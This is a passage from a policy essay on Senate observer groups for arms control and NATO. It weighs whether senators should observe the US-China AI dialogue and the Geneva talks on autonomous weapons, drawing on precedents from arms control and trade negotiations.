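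Polarisation explains the group's silence less well than it explains the treaty votes. Leaders of both parties sponsored the 2010 extension, opposed Paul in 2013 and kept appointing members. They may not have wanted to use the group much, but they did not fight over it. Distrust between the parties probably did more harm by discouraging presidents from negotiating treaties, since they could see how hard it would be to get 67 votes.

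The way the group met in 2009 and 2010 may also have weakened the case for it. Once its briefings were open to everyone on Foreign Relations and Armed Services, they looked much like closed committee briefings, with the same officials answering the same senators, so Paul's claim of duplication was partly right. The committees could not easily copy a small group with a lasting place on the American delegation, but the Working Group had hardly used its place there.

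### The 2013 proposals and the doubts about them

Paul's amendment prompted some arms control supporters to ask for more than the group's survival. That month a member of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation co-wrote an article urging the Senate to bring back the Arms Control Observer Group. On 18 March the Center published his replies to objections.

One objection was that senators would no longer take the bipartisan interest in arms control that they had in the 1980s. He accepted that partisanship, the end of the Cold War and a decline in knowledge of nuclear policy made the task harder, but he thought other conditions of the group's success could return. The original observers had time to get used to a treaty before voting on it, whereas the administration had needed a quick vote on New START. The original group's organisers had also taken care to make senators feel part of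 the process. He suggested recruiting first from senators still interested in how the administration carried out New START and the promises attached to it.

He was right about the deadline. START I's expiry hurried the talks of 2009, while in 2013 the next expiry was eight years away. But there was no deadline partly because there were no talks. The original group began about ten weeks before a negotiation opened, and its members soon had a delegation to visit and changing positions to argue about. A group formed in 2013 would have had neither, and it is hard to see how senators could have felt part of a process that had not started. Levin's preliminary negotiations never led to a treaty.

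Other critics asked whether the Observer Group would be the body Kyl had used against New START under another name. The Center's writer replied that senators had taken the old group more seriously, so Kyl could not have used it in the same way, but admitted this was speculation. Wallop's record gives reason to doubt it. He sat in the original group with colleagues who took it very seriously, and he still fought both the INF Treaty and START I. He failed because few senators voted with him, whereas Kyl had most of his party behind him.

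It is also unclear what reviving the Observer Group would change. S. Res. 64 already let Working Group members serve as official observers on American delegations. A revived group could have a narrower subject, which would keep it from drifting towards whatever security issue was in the news, and party leaders could choose new members. But they could do the same within the Working Group by appointing senators who wanted to follow arms control and approving their trips.

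### After New START

New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in early February 2026, and no treaty replaced it. Both governments are now free to deploy as many long-range weapons as they choose.

The Senate also lost a source of information, which NTI, a nuclear policy organisation that the former Observer Group co-chairman Sam Nunn helped to found, describes in NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t*. In its 2010 resolution of ratification, the Senate had required the administration to:

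- notify it of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the treaty's main limits;
- certify each year that satellites and other American technical means could monitor Russian compliance;
- brief it before and after each meeting of the commission that dealt with the treaty's operation;
- report each year on how the treaty was working;
- report each year on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not limit.

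These requirements ended with the treaty. For 15 years they had given senators regular information about Russian forces and a reason to question officials, without anyone travelling to Geneva. They may also have made the Working Group seem unnecessary. They bound the administration whether or not a senator took an interest, while the observers of the 1980s had relied on goodwill for much of what they learned. But they covered how an existing treaty was working and could not give senators a part in writing the next one.

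NTI proposes to fill the gap through the annual defence bill. An administration that decided to raise American forces above the old limits would have to assess the likely Russian and Chinese responses, the cost to the modernisation programme and the reactions of allies. It would also have to describe its strategy for limiting Russian and Chinese weapons. The article does not mention the Working Group. NTI's approach is more practical while there are no talks to observe, but it would not prepare senators for a new negotiation, as the observer role was meant to do.

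### The NATO Observer Group

The Senate NATO Observer Group, by contrast, has no basis in law but has been active since Shaheen and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, revived it in 2018. According to NOTUS, its members regularly attend NATO summits and meet allied leaders, and Shaheen led a bipartisan delegation to the summit in Ankara in July 2026. Allies value the contact because it gives them a view of Washington other than the president's. Donald Trump's disputes with European governments over issues including Greenland and the war with Iran have made that view more important to them.

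Shaheen and Tillis count the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO among the group's major achievements. They say the group built support in the Senate and helped speed approval after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Senate approved both countries by 95 to 1 on 3 August, less than a month after the allies signed the protocols. The invasion was surely the larger cause. As with the enlargement of 1998, most senators already wanted the result, and there was little to negotiate.

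Unlike the Observer Group in Geneva, the NATO group mostly reassures friendly governments and rarely has to advise American negotiators on terms. It also has a summit to attend almost every year, while arms control observers have had long periods without talks. This must explain much of the difference in activity between the two groups, and the Working Group's charter and budget did not make up for the lack of talks.

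Tillis told NOTUS that the group's success was "very much personality-driven" and that earlier versions lapsed when their leaders did not put in the time. He and Shaheen are both leaving Congress. They introduced a bill in 2025 to make the group permanent, and Tillis hoped to attach it to the defence bill or a year-end package before he left.

The bill has not advanced. Tillis said nobody opposed the group's existence, but some senators wanted to decide which committees its leaders should come from or to fold it into a committee. He called the quarrel "silly or petty". The founders of the Observer Group avoided this problem in 1985 by making the senior members of Foreign Relations and Armed Services its leaders alongside Stevens. S. Res. 64 instead leaves the choice to the party leaders, whatever committees their appointees sit on. Either rule might settle the argument over the NATO group,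 though a committee that lost could still feel that the group was intruding on its work.

A permanent group could still be inactive, as the Working Group has been, but it would be less likely to lapse completely when its founders retire. Tillis and Shaheen have suggested Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent, as their successors. Rounds is interested but said that the Senate's leaders had not approached him, and King's office declined to comment. The retirements of Shaheen and Durbin will also leave two vacancies in the Working Group. Its 2025 appointments expire when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and the party leaders will then have to decide whom to appoint next.

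## Senate observers for negotiations on AI

The Working Group has had no US-Russian arms talks to follow since 2010, but as of December 2026 the United States is taking part in two sets of international talks on AI. One is a dialogue with China about the risks of the most advanced models. The other is a United Nations process in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. Neither is close to producing a treaty.

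### The talks under way

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The most significant result came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

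Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at first described a narrow purpose, developing practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the first session took place during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations, where officials also discussed tariff cuts.

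Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Beforehand Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence", "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House then announced that the countries had formally established the dialogue, would hold another exchange by November and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The leaders announced no limits on building advanced models, no common testing standards and no way of checking compliance. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*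 (2026).

Trump and Xi came closer to a commitment in Shenzhen on 19 November, but only Bessent's description of it is public. The next day he told CNBC that they had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first promise would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so there is no text to settle which promise they made. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

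On 21 November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, launched a two-year process in Geneva for "the elaboration of an international instrument" on autonomous weapons. The conference's president said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could weaken the result. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the parties left open whether the rules would be binding.

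### What senators have asked for

Senators' views on talking to Beijing do not strictly follow party lines. Semafor interviewed three senators after the May summit. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the dialogue as a step towards "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he would be "very wary" because he doubted China was trustworthy and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

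Six months earlier, Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, had introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). Senators could support both that aim and a limited agreement with China, but they would probably disagree about what the United States should give up to reach that agreement.

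The most detailed request came on 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit. Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump asking him to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI. They wanted the talks to cover oversight of models, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to extracts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

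IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that the senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They compared the task with the US-Soviet arms talks, in which two hostile governments agreed on ways to verify compliance. At the time, their party leader, Chuck Schumer, was instead pressing Trump for tighter limits on China's access to American chips.

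In both 1985 and 2026, senators wrote to influence a president just before his government met its main rival. But Dole and Byrd had the support of the whole Senate and asked for places on the delegation. Van Hollen had 16 co-signers, all from the party out of power, and the published extracts contain no request for senators to attend the talks. Tammy Duckworth, one of the signers, co-chairs the Working Group, and Kim is a member. They could have raised AI there too, although there is no known record of the group discussing it.

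There appears to be no published proposal to give senators observer status in AI negotiations. Advocates of an AI agreement have written mostly about its terms. One of the most far-reaching texts is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. In its preamble, the parties are "alarmed" by the prospect that such AI would kill everyone. In the House, Greg Casar of Texas wants to ban superintelligent AI and pursue agreements like those of the Cold War, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The arguments below about observers are therefore inferences from the arms control and trade records, and no one has tested them on AI.

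### Where the arms control analogy breaks down

Reagan's officials had reason to welcome Senate observers, since they needed 67 votes for any treaty they signed. Trump needs no Senate votes for an exchange of views, an incident channel or an oral understanding. Even a binding agreement on testing AI models could be an executive agreement.

The Geneva negotiations are more likely to lead to a treaty vote. The Senate consented to the weapons convention and to each of its protocols that the United States has joined, so a president would probably submit a binding protocol on autonomous weapons to the Senate too. But American diplomats have just opposed a commitment to binding rules, and drafting is scheduled to last until late 2028. Many of the senators who might observe the negotiations now could leave office before a vote, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

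Verified treaties have become rare, so a Senate group that waited for one might wait a long time. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

Congress may still have to vote on an AI agreement, though probably on a bill rather than a treaty. In the 1980s the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they were negotiating over and could order them destroyed. Companies own the leading American AI models, and the government tests those models before release under a voluntary scheme, as Van Hollen and his colleagues noted. To keep a promise to Beijing that every advanced model would pass certain tests, a president would need the companies' cooperation or a law requiring it. A law needs a majority in the House and, usually, 60 senators to end debate. Congress was already working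 on domestic rules in September 2026, when Semafor reported a growing consensus behind a bipartisan Senate bill. Negotiators would want to know what that bill was likely to require before offering China anything similar.

Companies would therefore be parties to the bargain in practice, even if they signed nothing. The principles in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) reflect this by covering choices inside AI laboratories as well as the duties of governments. Companies also lobby the senators who might serve as observers. OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge members to pass safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An observer in Geneva in 1985 could learn most of what mattered from the delegation, but an observer at AI talks would also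 need to hear from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

AI also changes faster than missile technology. START I took nine years to negotiate, and a missile that existed when the talks began was usually still in service when they ended. AI companies replace their leading models every few months. Negotiators would probably have to write general duties into the main agreement and leave thresholds and tests to a technical body that could revise them. Senators who stopped paying attention after the signing would miss most of the important decisions. Reports and briefings like those the Senate required under New START would help senators follow these decisions better than visits to a delegation would.

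No single Senate committee is responsible for AI agreements, whereas the founders of the observer group had to satisfy only two main committees in 1985. Foreign Relations handles treaties, and Armed Services would claim jurisdiction over military uses. Commerce covers much of the domestic regulation, Banking handles export controls, and Finance oversees the Treasury, whose secretary speaks for the American side of the dialogue. The Intelligence Committee would want to judge whether the United States could detect Chinese cheating.

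### The trade model

Trade negotiations are another precedent, and in some ways a closer one, because they give members of Congress an official role in talks that do not end in a two-thirds vote. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* explains that Congress has periodically passed laws to authorise negotiations by presidents, to approve the agreements or to put them into effect. The Trade Act of 1974 made some members official advisers.

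| | Observer Group, 1985 | Trade advisers, 1974 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Senate resolution, which the administration accepted | Statute |
| Who chooses | The two party leaders | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, on the advice of two committee chairmen |
| Members | Twelve senators, six from each party | Five senators and five representatives, with no more than three of each five from one party |
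| Committees | No reserved places | Senate Finance and House Ways and Means |
| Information | Whatever the administration chose to share | The US Trade Representative must keep advisers informed |
| Expected vote | Two-thirds of the Senate | Usually a simple majority in each house |

A 2015 trade law, which expired in 2021, gave Congress more leverage than senators had as observers of arms talks. Congress promised to vote on trade agreements quickly and without amendments, but it could withdraw the promise if the administration failed to consult it. If an administration didn't keep the observers informed, they could only threaten to vote against the finished treaty.

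Access to trade talks has not guaranteed support for the results. In 2015 senators could read the draft of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, an agreement among 12 countries, in a guarded room in the Capitol, but could not take their notes away. The United States signed the agreement in 2016, but Congress never voted on it, and Trump withdrew the following year. Presidents can also conclude trade agreements without asking Congress to approve the text, as Trump did with China in 2020.

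Presidents have resisted laws that require them to show Congress their drafts. *The United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement* (2023) describes a 2023 act that regulates how the administration negotiates trade agreements with Taiwan and how Congress approves them. The act required the administration to share negotiating texts for later agreements. Biden signed it but said he would treat those requirements as nonbinding where they infringed his power to negotiate. George H. W. Bush had responded in much the same way to the condition on his delegation in 1990.

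Congress would have a stronger constitutional case for a role in some AI talks than in others. The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that Congress's influence over an agreement depends partly on whether the subject falls under a power that the Constitution gives to Congress or to the president. Congress has the power to regulate commerce, which includes sales of chips and AI services, so it could reasonably claim a part in an agreement on testing commercial models. An understanding about who may order a military strike is much closer to the president's role as commander-in-chief.

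The trade advisers might have a claim to attend part of the current talks. American and Chinese officials held their first AI session during a round of trade consultations, so advisers from the Finance Committee could ask to attend the tariff discussions and stay for the rest. The administration could reply that an exchange of views on AI safety is not a trade negotiation, and it would probably have the better argument.

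### How a group could work

Party leaders could set up an observer group fastest. Schumer formed a similar group on AI in 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, Rob Portman, a former Republican senator, called it "the way Congress should work". The four senators held forums with outside experts, and the resulting roadmap, published under the name Senate AI Working Group, sets out the policies they agreed on. They worked on domestic law and were not part of a negotiating delegation.

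A statute would last longer and could require the administration to share information. But it would need the House's approval and the president's signature, and it could easily stall over committee rights, as Tillis and Shaheen's bill on the NATO group did. It seems better to start with a Senate resolution and then reach an agreement with the administration, as the Senate did for the 1985 group.

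Senate leaders may not need a new group to observe the Geneva talks. S. Res. 64 lets members of the Working Group observe talks on limiting conventional weapons, a category that clearly includes autonomous weapons. The Senate would only have to settle whether the group's authority has expired. The dialogue with China fits the group's mandate less well, because testing a commercial model before release is not arms control. The Senate could add AI to the group's list of subjects in one sentence, as it added missile defences and export controls in 1999.

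If the chairman and senior minority member of six committees each had a place, the group would be evenly split between the parties and have 12 members, the same number as in 1985. Adding the two party leaders would make 14. Chairmen have little time, so the rules should let them send another member of their committee, provided that the same person keeps coming. The briefings of 2009 and 2010 had no such condition and drew a changing group of around 20 senators. A House group would make more sense than it did in 1985, because the House would have to pass any law that put an AI agreement into effect.

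**Clearances and staff.** Senators can see classified material because of their office, but their aides need security clearances. Expertise is the harder problem. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), citing the stalled meeting of 2024, advise both governments in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* to pair senior officials with technical experts. Senators would need the same help to judge whether a proposed test measured anything useful. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the $60,000 that S. Res. 64 allows most co-chairmen would not pay for one experienced AI engineer. The group could borrow specialists from the national laboratories or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Specialists on loan from AI companies would know more about current models but would have a conflict of interest.

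Observers need to see an American proposal before the delegation presents it. They had no warning before the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty. An administration negotiating on AI could agree in advance to brief the group before any major change of position, and to let each member and one cleared aide read drafts in a secure room. It would probably refuse to share internal papers on its minimum terms, as the Reagan administration did with the INF record, but senators could give useful advice without them.

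The group would have to protect company secrets as well as diplomatic ones. Under the Trade Act of 1974, industry representatives with clearances advise on trade negotiations and can see confidential texts. In 2012 Ron Wyden, who chaired the Finance Committee's trade subcommittee, complained that they had better access to the Pacific trade talks than most of Congress. Senators would have the same complaint if AI companies saw drafts first. The incident channel needs stricter rules, because early news of a failure at a named company could move its share price or help an attacker. Observers could review officials' use of the channel some weeks later, without receiving the alerts.

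### The case for observers without a treaty vote

Observers would give Congress information during negotiations, when existing law gives it very little. Under the original Case Act of 1972, the secretary of state had to send Congress executive agreements within 60 days after they took effect, according to Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. A later amendment extended reporting to important nonbinding instruments, but the State Department has considerable discretion over which ones count, and an oral understanding like the one in Shenzhen leaves no text to send. Cato Institute (2026) argues that such transparency "is not the same as consent" and quotes the Foreign Relations Committee's view that reporting does not replace consultation.

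A witness from Congress could also have helped clarify Bessent's two descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement. Senators who had attended the preparatory talks, or been fully briefed on them, would know whether the American side meant all military decisions or only major ones. The ABM dispute lasted almost three years partly because senators had to reconstruct what negotiators had meant 13 years earlier. Observers would help less with a voluntary commitment, which has no formal interpretation for the Senate to defend, but they would still make it harder for a later president to misdescribe the commitment.

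The strongest practical reason to appoint observers is that an agreement on testing would need legislation. Observers could tell negotiators which duties Congress might impose on companies and learn from them which duties China might match. Observers would also give Beijing a reason to believe that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. Blumenthal and others who distrust China would be particularly useful members, because their support would reassure colleagues more than Van Hollen's would.

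Some opponents of an agreement might also want observers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research organisation, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make Americans comply. If they are right, the United States should sign only an agreement it can verify, and sceptical senators at the talks would help to hold American negotiators to that. Concern about cheating also led the observers of 1985 to press the Soviet delegation about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

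### The case against

The most serious objection to Senate observers is that they would make modest talks impossible. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a technical exchange about shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without negotiated commitments. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. Senators are unlikely to respect that boundary, since many of them most want to discuss chips and intellectual property. Chinese engineers might also say less about a dangerous failure if they thought an American politician would repeat it on television. The objection is weaker if the talks move on to commitments, which would become a political matter with or without observers.

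No public evidence shows that an official observer leaked a negotiating secret, although details of SALT II reached the press during the talks and Kyl's staff memo reached a blog in 2009. More people would want to buy what an observer at AI talks knew, because a draft testing rule could be worth a great deal to a company or its investors. That was not true of most drafts on missile inspections.

Delay is a risk mainly if officials have to wait for senators before changing a position. Having to inform the group would delay the talks by a few days at most, but if officials also needed its approval, the talks could stop. No arms control group ever had the power to block a change in position, and the Justice Department would surely call such a power unconstitutional. The incident channel should not depend on the group, since an alert may require an answer within hours.

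A hostile member could do as Kyl did in 2009 and 2010 and use briefings to build a case against the agreement. That member would have less leverage than Kyl, whose demands mattered only while 34 senators could block the treaty. In AI talks without a Senate vote, an opponent could embarrass the administration but could not stop it from making a voluntary commitment. A friendly observer would also have less influence, because the administration could ignore the observer's advice with little consequence.

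This may be why no administration has offered senators a place. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, so observers who wanted a formal agreement would be pushing him towards something he has rejected. He would have more reason to invite them if he wanted Congress to pass a law as part of a deal with Xi. Until then, senators would have to use their existing powers over budgets, nominations and the defence bill to influence him.
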